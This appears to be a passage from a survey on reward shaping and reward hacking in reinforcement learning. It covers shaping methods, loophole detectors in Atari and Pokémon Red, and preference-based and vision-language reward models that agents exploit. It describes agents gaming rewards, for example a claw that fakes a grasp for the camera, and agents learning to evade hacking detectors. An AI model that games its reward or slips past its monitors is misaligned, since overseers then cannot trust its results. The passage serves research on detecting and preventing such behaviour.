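Initial Q-values are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko recommend adding a suitable constant to the potentials instead. The constant can't apply to final states, whose potentials must stay at zero. It may therefore create a large reward or penalty for ending the game, which matters most when episodes are short or when some endings are better than others.

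Some misleading rewards remain whatever constant the designer chooses. In a very long version of the original corridor, with γ = 0.99, a step forward from position p earns 0.99(p + 1) − p, or 0.99 − 0.01p. Beyond position 99 this is negative, so the agent loses helper reward for moving in the right direction. It would lose more by standing still or going back, but an agent that hasn't tried those actions hasn't learned that.

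### Why novelty bonuses don't fit the formula

Ng and colleagues' potential is a fixed number for each state. A novelty bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience, so no fixed table of potentials can reproduce it. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of such bonuses, warns that they may not be potential-based and may therefore change which policy is best.

Researchers had already relaxed the original conditions by letting the potential depend on the action or on time. One group proposed a way to convert any reward that depends only on the current situation into a potential-based one, but later work found that the conversion could change the best policy. Bonuses that depend on the agent's whole training history were even harder to handle.

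Forbes, Gupta and Villalobos-Arias (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the theorem to potentials that depend on arbitrary variables, as long as the task is divided into episodes. Their method, PBIM, pays the agent its novelty bonuses as usual and takes them all back on the last step. If U is the discounted sum of the bonuses so far and the episode has N steps, the last step adds

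−U / γᴺ⁻¹

The agent discounts this final amount by γᴺ⁻¹, so its value at the start of the episode is exactly −U, which cancels the bonuses.

The same reasoning applies halfway through an episode, because any bonus the agent earns from then on will cancel out by the end. The bonuses it has already received will also be deducted, but nothing it does now can change their value. This works only if a bonus does not depend on what the agent does later. A second version of the method first subtracts the average bonus from each one, which reduces the incentive to prolong an episode and postpone the deduction.

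*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalized the method into generalized reward matching (GRM), which allows bonuses to be subtracted earlier. Each bonus, adjusted for discounting, must be subtracted exactly once and never before the agent receives it. The simplest form subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With a delay of one step and γ = 0.99, an agent that earns a bonus of 1 followed by a bonus of 0.2 receives 1, then 0.2 − 1/0.99 ≈ −0.81. The agent is therefore rewarded when its surroundings become more novel and penalized when they become more familiar.

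These methods sped up learning in small grid and cliff-walking tasks. In 2025 some of the same researchers tried them on Montezuma's Revenge.

### A penalty of ten billion billion

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the game's score plus the bonus from random network distillation (RND). With PBIM, the agent almost immediately settled on a single action, standing still, and never scored a point.

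The cause was the division by γᴺ⁻¹. An episode could last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99, so cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step takes a penalty of more than 10¹⁹ on the last. Forbes and colleagues observed rewards of the expected size in their runs. In the earlier successful tests, the longest episode had 640 steps, which gives a penalty of only about 600. The mathematics is still correct, since discounting reduces the huge penalty to 1 as valued at the first step, but a neural network can't learn from numbers this large.

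A shorter delay avoids the explosion. Forbes and colleagues tried many delays for GRM and found that a one-step delay worked best, but the agent still scored lower than with the ordinary RND bonus. Subtracting a bonus so soon also removes most of the encouragement it was supposed to provide.

They also tested policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which Behboudian and colleagues proposed in 2022. It multiplies the helper reward by a number that falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training. Once that number reaches 0, the agent learns from the score alone, so the helper reward can no longer change the best policy. In this test, it reached 0 halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its scores dropped quickly as that point approached and never recovered.

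The theorem could not have prevented this. It guarantees that the best policy stays the same once the bonus is removed, but not that the agent can find that policy, or keep a good one, when rewards are as rare as they are in this game.

### Changing only the bonuses that mislead

Forbes and colleagues argue that the earlier methods are stricter than necessary. PBIM and GRM make the total future helper reward the same whatever the agent does next, and PIES eventually removes the helper reward altogether. But a helper reward can depend on the agent's actions without changing the best policy. One that equals the game's reward, for example, doubles every return. Forbes and colleagues prove that no potential-based method can produce this helper reward in any task where actions matter.

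Their alternative, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when it would alter which actions are worth taking. It relies on the *critic*, the part of the agent that predicts future rewards. The critic makes separate predictions for the score and for the novelty bonus:

- v is the score the agent expects from its current state if it follows its present policy.
- q is the score it expects if it takes a particular action first.
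- w is the total bonus it expects from its current state, and w′ is the total it expects from the next one.
- b is the bonus it receives for the action.

The program compares the state's total value with the action's:

d = (v + w) − (q + b + γw′)

If q is less than v, the action is worse than usual for the score, and the program adds min(0, d − ε) to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number. If q is at least v, it adds max(0, d).

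Suppose v is 10 and w is 2, for a total of 12. An action that leads to an interesting dead end has an expected score of 8, an immediate bonus of 3 and later bonuses worth 2 after discounting. Its total is 13, so the agent would choose it even though it reduces the score. ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus from 3 to just under 2, bringing the total just below 12. If that bonus had been 1, the total would have been 11 and ADOPS would have left the bonus unchanged. A dull but useful action has an expected score of 10.5, no immediate bonus and later bonuses worth 1. Its total is 11.5, so ADOPS adds a bonus of 0.5, raising the total to 12.

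Unlike PBIM, the method doesn't need episodes, and it lets the agent keep receiving bonuses throughout training. It uses predictions about the particular game to decide which bonuses are harmless, so it doesn't contradict the converse that Ng and colleagues proved.

The method's reliance on those predictions is also its weakness. The proof assumes that the values are accurate and that the learning algorithm doesn't settle on a policy when a small change would clearly improve it. Forbes and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable for any competent algorithm, but the values are inaccurate early in training. Before the agent has found any points, the critic may predict the same score for every action. The formula then raises the bonuses of the least novel actions, which weakens the incentive to explore when the agent needs it most.

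Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a second version, called ADOPES, that phases in the correction. The agent starts with the ordinary RND bonus, and the correction grows from zero to full strength as the critic improves.

| Method | What happens to the novelty bonus | Runs | Score compared with ordinary RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBIM | The agent repays it on the last step | 1 for each version | Always zero |
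| GRM | The agent repays it one step later | 10 for each version | Lower (p = 0.031, or 0.009 with averaging) |
| PIES | It fades to zero by halfway | 20 | Lower, but not significantly (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | The program corrects it throughout | 20 | Higher, with no significant difference reported |
| ADOPES | The program phases in the correction | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

The evidence that the new methods beat PIES is strong, with p-values below 0.0001. A p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. The evidence that ADOPES beats ordinary RND is much weaker. Forbes and colleagues tried three versions of their method, and a common correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017. All of these results come from one game.

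The third version, ADOPES with half the usual novelty bonus, learned faster than the others. Forbes and colleagues concluded that the standard RND setting was probably too high, which would also explain why PIES did well while its bonus was shrinking. They did not test RND alone at the lower setting, which might close some of the gap between RND and a well-tuned competitor without any correction.

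They divided the game's own rewards by 1,000 to preserve their relative sizes, instead of clipping them as in earlier RND experiments.

### A loop in the score survives

Forbes and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean that an agent pursues the helper reward at the expense of the game's own reward. Their guarantee treats the score as the goal, so it also preserves any loophole in the score.

In the game with the reappearing coin and the single prize, coins were worth 9.5 points and the prize 6.1 at a discount factor of 0.999. Potential-based shaping subtracts the starting potential from both. If that potential is 4, the coins are worth 5.5 and the prize 2.1, so the coins are still worth 3.4 points more. A larger potential near the prize might lead the agent to try the prize sooner, but with enough training the agent would go back to the coins.

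The middle-room bug in Montezuma's Revenge would remain in the same way. A designer might use a potential that rises when Joe picks up a key and falls when he loses it. The helper reward would then cancel out over each round of the loop, but the game would still add points when the key vanished on the skull's platform.

ADOPS could even make such a loop harder to leave. Suppose the critic has correctly learned that using the bug earns more points than going on to new rooms. Leaving would then lower the expected score, so ADOPS cuts any novelty bonus large enough to make leaving attractive. An ordinary RND bonus might have drawn the agent away. ADOPS has no way to distinguish a bonus that distracts the agent from the goal from one that corrects for a flawed score.

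The guarantee is more useful when the designer can write a reward for the real goal and treat everything else as a helper reward. In CoastRunners, the true reward could be for finishing the race, and the potential could be the boat's distance along the course. Circling in the lagoon would return the boat to the same potential and earn no net helper reward. Adding the same helper reward to the game's own score would not have stopped OpenAI's agent from circling.

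Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the return from the true reward separately from the shaped return. They warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and a designer who looks only at the shaped return may not notice. Reporting the two separately would have revealed the problem with the circling bicycle, which kept collecting helper reward but got no closer to its goal, but it would not reveal the middle-room bug, because there the true reward rises too.

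## How can a loophole be detected and closed?

Once someone has seen an agent exploit a loophole, a short program can usually recognise the trick and cancel its benefit. Loopholes that nobody has noticed are harder to detect, because a program has to rely on general warning signs, such as repetition or a score that rises without progress, and legitimate play can produce the same signs.

### A detector for the middle room

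In the middle-room bug, Joe jumps from a rope onto the skull's platform, and the game takes his key and adds points although no door has opened. Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector for this jump. It runs during the search whenever a copy of the game gains points, and makes two checks:

1. It cuts a square of 20 by 20 pixels from a part of the screen that identifies the middle room, and compares it with stored squares from the middle rooms of different levels. The measure is the Euclidean distance √Σ(aⱼ − bⱼ)², where aⱼ and bⱼ are the brightness of pixel j in the two squares. A distance below a small threshold means that Joe is in the middle room.
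2. It compares each of the last four frames with the next, looking only at the area around the rope. If the largest change in any pixel exceeds a threshold, the program concludes that Joe has just jumped.

If both checks succeed, the program marks the copy as dead. A dead copy can't become the leader, and the program overwrites it as it would after any other death. The program also doesn't save a dead copy's state, so the points never enter the tree of saved states from which it later takes its demonstrations.

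The detector doesn't check whether Joe has lost a key. It would also cancel a legitimate reward in the same room, such as the points for the torch, if Joe earned it just after moving near the rope. Mhammedi and Cohan don't report how often the detector makes mistakes. An occasional false alarm does little harm, because the search has 127 other copies. A missed exploit is more serious, because a single looping copy could take over the search.

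The detector works only during the search. The demonstrations should not contain the trick, but an agent could rediscover it in training, and the game would still award the points. Mhammedi and Cohan describe only one exploit check for the finished policies, which is for the treasure room curse.

### Two ways to exclude the treasure room curse

Go-Explore filtered routes by level instead of detecting the curse directly. For each run, Ecoffet and colleagues discarded every route that ended below the highest level the search had reached. An agent cannot leave the treasure room after triggering the curse, so a route that reached level two could not have triggered it on level one. The filter also discarded legitimate routes that ended on level one, but this did no harm because training needed only the best remaining route from each run.

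The filter can't check the last treasure room, so a route that triggered the curse on the highest level reached would pass. This was unlikely in the original experiment, since only one of the 100 runs finished level two, but it could happen more often in a longer search. The filter also requires the level number, which Ecoffet and colleagues had withheld from the search in these runs. They applied the filter after the search had already devoted part of its effort to collecting jewels.

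The filter did not stop the policies from finding the curse during training. But they finished level one in 99.8 per cent of test games, which would have been impossible if they had often become stuck in the first treasure room. Each demonstration showed the agent how to leave, and the agent was unlikely to find the exact sequence for staying by chance.

Mhammedi and Cohan put their safeguard in the program that evaluates the policies. It counts consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points and discards the game if it finds 30 or more. Honest play is unlikely to trigger this rule, because Joe normally has only a few seconds in the treasure room and then earns other amounts for keys and doors. The rule still allows up to 29 jewels in a row, worth 29,000 points, or about 15 per cent of the average policy score.

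This rule mainly protects the reported score. The agent still receives its reward for every jewel in training, so its incentive to use the curse is unchanged. But the rule can affect which version of the policy is kept. During training, the evaluator periodically plays ten games with the latest network and keeps track of the best version so far. A version that used the curse would probably win this comparison if the rule didn't exclude the games where it did so. If it used the curse in three games, it is judged on the other seven, so the curse neither helps nor hurts it.

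Discarding games can also hide a fault. The final score is an average over 500 games with the selected network. If the evaluator discarded 100 of them, the average would cover only the 400 in which the policy behaved properly. Mhammedi and Cohan do not report how many games they discarded. Publishing that number, or scoring those games as zero, would show whether a policy often got stuck.

### Penalising repetition in Pokémon Red

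A program can detect that an agent is repeating the same actions without identifying the cause. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) built such a system for three early tasks in Pokémon Red: leaving the house, reaching tall grass and winning the first battle against a rival. Their early agents paced between two tiles, pressed the A button repeatedly or did nothing.

Pacing earned points because the published reward includes 0.2 points for each unit of distance moved, whether or not the agent has been there before. If one tile counts as one unit, 100 steps of pacing earn 20 points, as much as reaching the tall grass. The loophole was in this helper reward. A potential-based reward for distance from the start would have cancelled out on every round trip.

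Mudireddy and Patibandla instead added penalties for three signs of a loop:

- The agent has visited the same position more than three times in an episode. The penalty increases after the fifth visit.
- The agent's last 20 actions contain a repetitive pattern, such as alternating between the A and B buttons.
- The agent keeps returning to within a short distance of a recent position.

The designers also penalised long runs of the same button, and removed the Start and Select buttons because agents kept opening menus. One agent had learned to save the game after coming downstairs. Removing a button completely closes any loophole that depends on it, but an agent playing the whole game would need the menu, for example to use items outside battle.

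In samples of 1,000 episodes, the share with loops fell from 41.2 to 4.7 per cent. This measure is biased towards the method because it uses the same signals that Mudireddy and Patibandla penalised. They counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one position more than ten times or triggered the action-pattern check more than 20 times. The drop therefore shows that agents learned to avoid the penalties. An agent could walk around a 30-tile circuit ten times and still count as normal.

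It is less clear whether the agents played better. With the complete system, they left the house in about 65 per cent of episodes, reached the grass in about 60 per cent and won the battle in about half, but Mudireddy and Patibandla give no success rates for agents trained without the penalties. They report that the later agents used a wider mix of buttons, and that the entropy of the actions (a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices) rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits. But the button percentages they give for the earlier agents imply an entropy of at least 1.9 bits, so this comparison is unreliable.

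Large penalties made training collapse, so Mudireddy and Patibandla had to reduce them by a factor of about ten, to between 0.02 and 0.2 points. They also gave a small bonus for breaking out of a repetitive pattern and another for using at least four different actions in quick succession. An agent could in principle exploit the first bonus by starting a pattern just to break it.

The designers also reduced repetition without a penalty by giving the network a map of the places it had already visited in each area, alongside the picture of the game. On the second task, agents with this map reached an average of 48.1 different positions per episode, compared with 34.2 without it. Some of the wandering apparently happened because the agent couldn't tell where it had been.

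### Points without progress

A program can detect the middle-room bug by checking whether the score keeps rising while the agent reaches no new rooms or levels. This works better than looking for repetition, because the bug's loop is slow and takes Joe through more than one room. The check requires the program to measure progress separately from points.

Ecoffet and colleagues show how to track the position, room and level of Joe, the player's character in Montezuma's Revenge, using only the picture. Joe contains a colour value that appears nowhere else on the screen, so a program can find him by searching for it. If he suddenly jumps from the far right to the far left, he has probably entered the room to the right. If he leaves the treasure room, he has started a new level. The console's memory also stores his room and position, but the two change at different moments while the screen is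 black between rooms, so a program that reads them then gets an impossible combination.

When Joe dies, his return to the entrance can also look like a move to a different room. Ecoffet and colleagues avoided this error by ending each search episode when he lost a life.

With such a counter, a researcher could set an alarm for any game in which the agent earns 40,000 points without finishing a level. That is about three times what the 2019 policies earned per level, so an agent that isn't exploiting a bug should seldom trigger it. The treasure room curse would trigger the alarm after at most 40 jewels. The middle-room bug could take much longer, about 115 rounds if each round earned 350 points, the rulebook's value for a key and a door.

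An alarm that triggers when an agent stays in familiar rooms could react sooner, but it would also flag an agent waiting for the first room's key to return. The alarm should therefore require both rising points and no progress. A waiting agent wouldn't trigger it, because the agent earns nothing until the key returns and then makes progress by using the key to open a door.

The program should also count progress within each playthrough, not over all of training. Otherwise it would have mistaken Go-Explore's play in Pitfall for looping, because Go-Explore's best score kept rising long after it had found every room.

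### Six detectors in 15 environments

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested whether general detectors can find hacks across many tasks. They recorded 15,247 training episodes from five learning algorithms in 15 environments: five Atari games (but not Montezuma's Revenge), four tasks in which a simulated body learns to move, three grid worlds and three environments built to provoke reward hacking.

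The system combines six detectors, and the table shows its F1 score when one of them is missing. F1 is an average of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of hacked episodes that the system catches), and it is low if either is low. With all six detectors, F1 is 0.800.

| What the detector looks for | Does it need a measure of the intended goal? | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
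| An unusual ratio of proxy reward to performance on the goal | Yes | 0.758 |
| A drop in the correlation between the two | Yes | 0.759 |
| Unusual sequences of three actions | No | 0.787 |
| Scores far outside the normal range | No | 0.789 |
| Unusual statistics in the series of rewards, such as sudden jumps | No | 0.792 |
| Interference with the code that calculates the reward | No | 0.796 |

The two most valuable detectors need a separate measure of success, so a designer who doesn't know how to measure the goal can't use them. But a measure can be too sparse for training and still be useful for detection. For example, an untrained agent would never reach a reward for finishing a level in Montezuma's Revenge, but a monitoring program could easily count finished levels.

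To find out which alarms were correct, Shihab and colleagues had three experts label 2,156 episodes. The experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They judged 21.3 per cent of the episodes to contain reward hacking. On this set, the system's precision was 78.4 per cent and its recall was 81.7 per cent.

For the other 13,091 episodes, Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as hacked if at least three of their own detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and don't use those labels to measure accuracy.

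The expert labels depend on the goals the researchers chose. For the simulated bodies, one goal was to use energy efficiently, so an agent that ran fast but wastefully might count as hacking a reward for speed. Someone who cared only about speed would disagree. The paper also gives two different values, 0.808 and 0.863, for the same measure of the combined system's accuracy, so the precision and recall are best read as rough figures.

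### What an alarm is worth when hacks are rare

Precision depends on how common hacking is. If p is the share of episodes that contain a hack, r is the recall and f is the share of honest episodes that trigger a false alarm, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Using the published figures, f is about 6.1 per cent. The table applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to 10,000 episodes, with different amounts of hacking.

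| Share of episodes hacked | Hacked episodes | Hacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3% | 2,130 | 1,740 | 479 | 78% |
| 5% | 500 | 409 | 579 | 41% |
| 1% | 100 | 82 | 603 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 609 | 1% |

When one episode in 100 contains a hack, about seven alarms in eight are false. The detectors' error rates haven't changed, but there are many more episodes without hacks for them to flag wrongly. The test environments included three designed to provoke hacking, so the hacking rate in ordinary training could well be lower than 21.3 per cent.

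A stricter threshold helps a little. Shihab and colleagues estimate that it could raise precision to 85–90 per cent, while recall would fall to 65–70 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, with a hacking rate of 1 per cent, about one alarm in five would be correct.

Testing the same policy several times helps much more, because an agent that has settled into a loop will usually repeat it in the next game. Suppose a researcher runs one policy for ten games and investigates only if the detector flags at least five. If the detector's errors were independent, a policy that never hacked would be investigated about once in 6,000 such tests, and a policy that hacked every game would be investigated more than 99 per cent of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because a detector that mistakes an unusual but legitimate strategy for a hack will probably do so in every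 game. Someone therefore still has to watch a recording before changing the reward.

A few recordings may also not show a hack. Shihab and colleagues found that most hacking developed gradually, but 24 per cent of cases appeared suddenly and 9 per cent came and went. Their system raised an alarm an average of 12.3 episodes after hacking began, soon enough to stop most training runs before they waste much computing time.

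Shihab and colleagues also tried to reduce hacking by changing the rewards, constraining the agent's behaviour and training it against adversarial examples. Together these measures cut the frequency of hacking by 54.6 per cent and lowered performance by 9.1 per cent. From a starting rate of 21.3 per cent, that would leave hacking in nearly one episode in ten. Akter (2026) gives the same reduction in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, alongside separate results for language models, so the later figure is not independent confirmation.

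They expect worse results outside controlled tests, partly because agents may learn to evade the detectors. An agent can learn this without intending to deceive. If an alarm reduces the reward, training favours whatever still earns points without triggering it, including versions of the same exploit that the detector misses. A detector that only notifies a researcher creates much less of this pressure.

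Designers can also look for mistakes before they release an agent. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method for finding errors in reward models, which learn to predict how much reward a behaviour deserves. The method generates imaginary behaviour that the model rates very highly, so that those ratings can be checked. In a simple navigation task, models trained by other methods wrongly gave high ratings to an agent that continued past the goal. The new method greatly reduced the share of neutral or unsafe states that the model classified as good. It can find only mistakes that appear in the behaviour it generates.

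### Choosing a repair

After finding a loophole, the designer can change the game, the reward or the rule that ends an episode. The table compares five repairs.

| Repair | How it could work in Montezuma's Revenge | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the game | Stop the skull's platform from taking keys | Other parts of the program, and comparisons with older scores |
| End the episode | Stop play when a detector recognises the trick | Honest games that trigger a false alarm |
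| Remove the reward | Give no points for a key lost on the platform | Learning, if the reward also guided honest play |
| Penalise repetition | Deduct points for returning to the same place | Necessary waiting and backtracking |
| Pay for each item once | Reward each door only the first time it opens | Tasks in which repeating an action is useful |

A patch removes the cause, so the designer no longer needs a detector. But small changes can cause problems in old games. When Mhammedi and Cohan held Pitfall's timer at 19:59, they had to write the minutes and seconds to two separate bytes of memory, using tables to convert them to the game's unusual encoding. They avoided 20:00 and 0:00 because both values had unintended effects. A patch also changes the test, so researchers may have to rerun old agents to compare them with new ones.

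Ending the episode makes the agent lose any points it could have earned later, which works well if the agent has much to lose. Suppose the trick earns b points and ends the game, while honest play would earn V more points. The agent still benefits from the trick if b is greater than V, so it may use the trick as its last move. The designer can prevent this by withholding the b points as well. In a game with many penalties, V can be negative, and an agent might then trigger the detector on purpose to escape further losses.

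Withholding the reward without ending the game does less harm after a false alarm, because the agent loses only one reward and can keep playing. In the middle room this would be enough to remove the incentive for the trick, because Joe would lose a useful key and gain nothing.

Removing a whole class of rewards is riskier. If jewels earned nothing, the agent would have no reason to use the treasure room curse, but it would also lose the reward that marks the end of a level. The evidence on dense, or frequent, rewards seems contradictory at first. Ecoffet and colleagues call attempts to write them a common cause of reward hacking, while Shihab and colleagues found 18.7 per cent less hacking with dense rewards than with sparse ones.

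The difference probably arises because Shihab and colleagues varied the frequency of the reward separately from how well it matched the goal. A good match had the larger effect, reducing hacking by 31.2 per cent. Frequent rewards help as long as they still match the goal, but outside an experiment, a designer who makes a reward more frequent usually has to reward something other than the goal, which makes the match worse.

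Penalising repetition requires the least knowledge of the loophole, but it does the most damage to legitimate play. Suppose the designer clips each reward to 1 and deducts 0.2 points for every pass through the same spot after the fifth. If Joe passes a spot 15 times while waiting for a key he needs, he loses 2 points, exactly as much as he gains by picking up the key and opening a door. If the wait were slightly longer, the agent would score higher by giving up on the level.

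The agent may also be unable to predict the penalty, because its fourth visit to a position can look the same as its third, but it loses points only on the fourth. Even the map in PokeRL shows only whether the agent has visited a place, not how many times.

Rewarding each item only once is safer here because it doesn't punish waiting. The second key earns nothing when Joe picks it up, but it opens a new door, which earns points. The designer has to decide what counts as the same item. In a boat race, the agent should probably be rewarded for each target once per lap, since otherwise it would have no guidance after the first lap. The definition also has to keep the number of items small, which the reward for new screens in Pokémon Red failed to do.

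In the treasure room, the designer could reward the agent for only as many jewels as a player can collect in a normal visit. The curse would still trap Joe, but he would earn nothing for any further jewels. An agent that triggered the curse would lose all the points available on later levels, so it would have a reason to avoid doing so.

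## Can people or other models supply a better reward?

People can often produce a better reward by judging an agent's behaviour than by writing a formula, because good play is easier to recognise than to define. But their mistakes then become part of the reward, and an agent can exploit them as it would a bug in a game. Models that compare pictures with written instructions also make mistakes, and agents trained with their ratings as an extra reward have sometimes done worse than agents trained without it.

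### Choosing the better of two clips

An Atari agent may need thousands of hours of play, far more than anyone could watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore asked people to judge a small sample. They used the answers to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how people would judge the rest. A person watches two clips of one to two seconds each and picks the better one or calls them equal. If the person can't compare them, the program discards the pair.

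The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Only the difference between the totals matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. If the totals are 2 and 1, the first clip has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. Training reduces a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so an unexpected answer changes the network more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which limits the effect of a careless answer.

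The agent trains on the predicted rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and never receives the score. Playing, judging and fitting the reward model happen at the same time, so people keep seeing the agent's latest behaviour.

Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison. The Atari experiments used 5,500 comparisons, which took about five hours and covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. At the US minimum wage, the labour cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing. From 900 comparisons made in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

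In most of the Atari games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of answers generated from the score, or slightly worse. In Enduro, a driving game, human answers worked better than training on the score itself. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom scores, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which in effect added a shaping reward.

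### A claw in front of the camera

In another experiment with human judges, a robot claw had to grasp an object while the judges watched from only one angle. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object, but never learned to handle it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

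More comparisons from the same view would not have helped, because the reward model had learned what the judges preferred and the judges were missing information. Someone had to notice that the judges were wrong, and nobody could have learned that from their answers alone.

### What happens when the labels stop

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. As an agent learns, it reaches situations unlike the ones people have judged, where the reward model may be badly wrong.

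Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that a reward model could fail even with labels collected throughout training. In nine games, their agent first imitated an expert game tester and then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons between clips. In most experiments, a program replaced the human annotator and preferred whichever clip had earned more points. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours at their estimate of 750 an hour.

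Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge. When Ibarz and colleagues added about 20 minutes of expert play and automatically generated extra comparisons from it, the agent reached about 3,000 points. The same learning method reached 4,640 when it trained on the real score. The expert's games averaged 33,220.

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The frozen model did not do significantly better in any game than a model trained alongside the agent, and it did much worse in Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye. In those games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the real score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the model.

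Continued feedback closes such loopholes because an agent that exploits an error in the reward model soon produces clips of the exploit. The annotator marks these clips down, and the next version of the model stops rewarding the behaviour. But the labels for a frozen reward model cover only what the original agent did. A new agent learns by a different path and probably runs into errors that the original never reached.

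Montezuma's Revenge makes these errors likely. Most pairs of clips contain no points, so they teach the model little. A label also applies to a whole 1.7-second clip, so the model may not learn which moment earned the reward. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents could exploit this imprecise timing in some games. For example, if the model rewarded Joe just before he touched a key, an agent could collect reward by standing beside the key without picking it up.

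"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" concludes that online feedback is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games, because persistent hacking appeared only with frozen reward models, which received no further feedback. The evidence mostly supports a narrower claim, that online feedback keeps the reward model close to the game's score. The program that replaced the human annotator judged clips by their points, so its feedback also preserved any loopholes in the score. It would have preferred a clip in which Joe's key vanished on the skull's platform and the score went up to one in which he walked towards a new room without scoring.

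Feedback also takes time. The human annotators in these experiments labelled new clips about every six hours. In that time, the agent made around 1.2 million decisions, equivalent to 22 hours of play at normal speed. Even with continued feedback, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score drop for a while as the predicted reward rose.

### What human annotators rewarded by mistake

When people replaced the program, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Montezuma's Revenge, Pong and Breakout, partly because the annotators were careless. They gave the wrong answer in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons, which matters little in most games but does significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where so few comparisons are informative.

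The annotators' idea of good play also differed from the game's scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which Joe died, although the game takes away no points for dying. The agent became passive, much like the agents that learned to stand still in Pitfall. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart.

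Ibarz and colleagues had expected people to help most in games that are hard to explore, by rewarding promising moves. The annotators did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour that made no progress. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle had also gone round in circles when it was rewarded for moving in a particular direction.

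Continued feedback didn't prevent any of this. It can correct a reward model that predicts the annotators' answers badly, but not annotators who reward the wrong thing.

### Reward for falling off a cliff

Because human judgement is expensive, researchers have tried to replace it with vision-language models. These models convert pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a sentence describing it get similar lists. A designer can write a walkthrough with instructions such as "climb down the ladder" and reward the agent whenever its recent play resembles the current instruction. The usual measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists when they are treated as arrows in space.

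Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, fine-tuned two reward models of this kind on labelled examples of expert play and tested them in Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter and the grid world Minigrid. One model, Pixl2R, based its reward on the current frame alone, and the other on how the scene had changed. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the task was to take the key and escape the room, agents earned reward over large areas of the screen, even for falling off cliffs.

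Huang and colleagues traced many of these errors to the similarity measure. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so they get similar numbers although they lead to different results. Play that completes only half of an instruction, or carries out its steps in the wrong order, can also get a high rating. To check this, the researchers reversed clips, cut them short, and added "do not" to instructions so that the pairs no longer matched, but the models still gave them high ratings. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents exploited the weakness by doing the easiest thing that earned reward, such as moving in the right direction, and avoided actions that required careful timing.

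Huang and colleagues then compared two kinds of error by deliberately corrupting a correct artificial reward. In one version they removed some of the rewards for reaching subgoals. In the other they kept all of those rewards and added small one-time rewards of 0.1 at places scattered over the map. The added rewards did more harm. Missing a deserved reward only returns the agent to the sparse-reward problem, while an undeserved reward draws it to a place where it has no reason to go.

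Huang and colleagues' mathematical argument treats the extra reward as an estimate of how much the agent can still earn from its current position. If the estimates are never too high, there is a known limit on how far the agent's policy can fall short of the best one, but a single overestimate can break the condition behind that limit. This shows that undeserved reward can do more damage, not that it always will. The experiment's comparison was also uneven, since 10 per cent of a map contains many more places than 10 per cent of the subgoals. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the effect, and that rewarding partly correct play can sometimes help exploration.

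Their repair, BiMI, makes the reward rarer. It pays nothing unless the similarity passes a high threshold, which they set using examples of correctly completed instructions. It pays at most once for each instruction, and it pays less for instructions that seem to succeed all the time:

reward = 1 − p

Here p is the share of steps in the previous round of training on which the instruction counted as fulfilled. If "climb the ladder" passes the threshold on 80 per cent of steps, whatever the agent is doing, the reward for it is only 0.2. The reward for an instruction that passes on 1 per cent of steps is 0.99.

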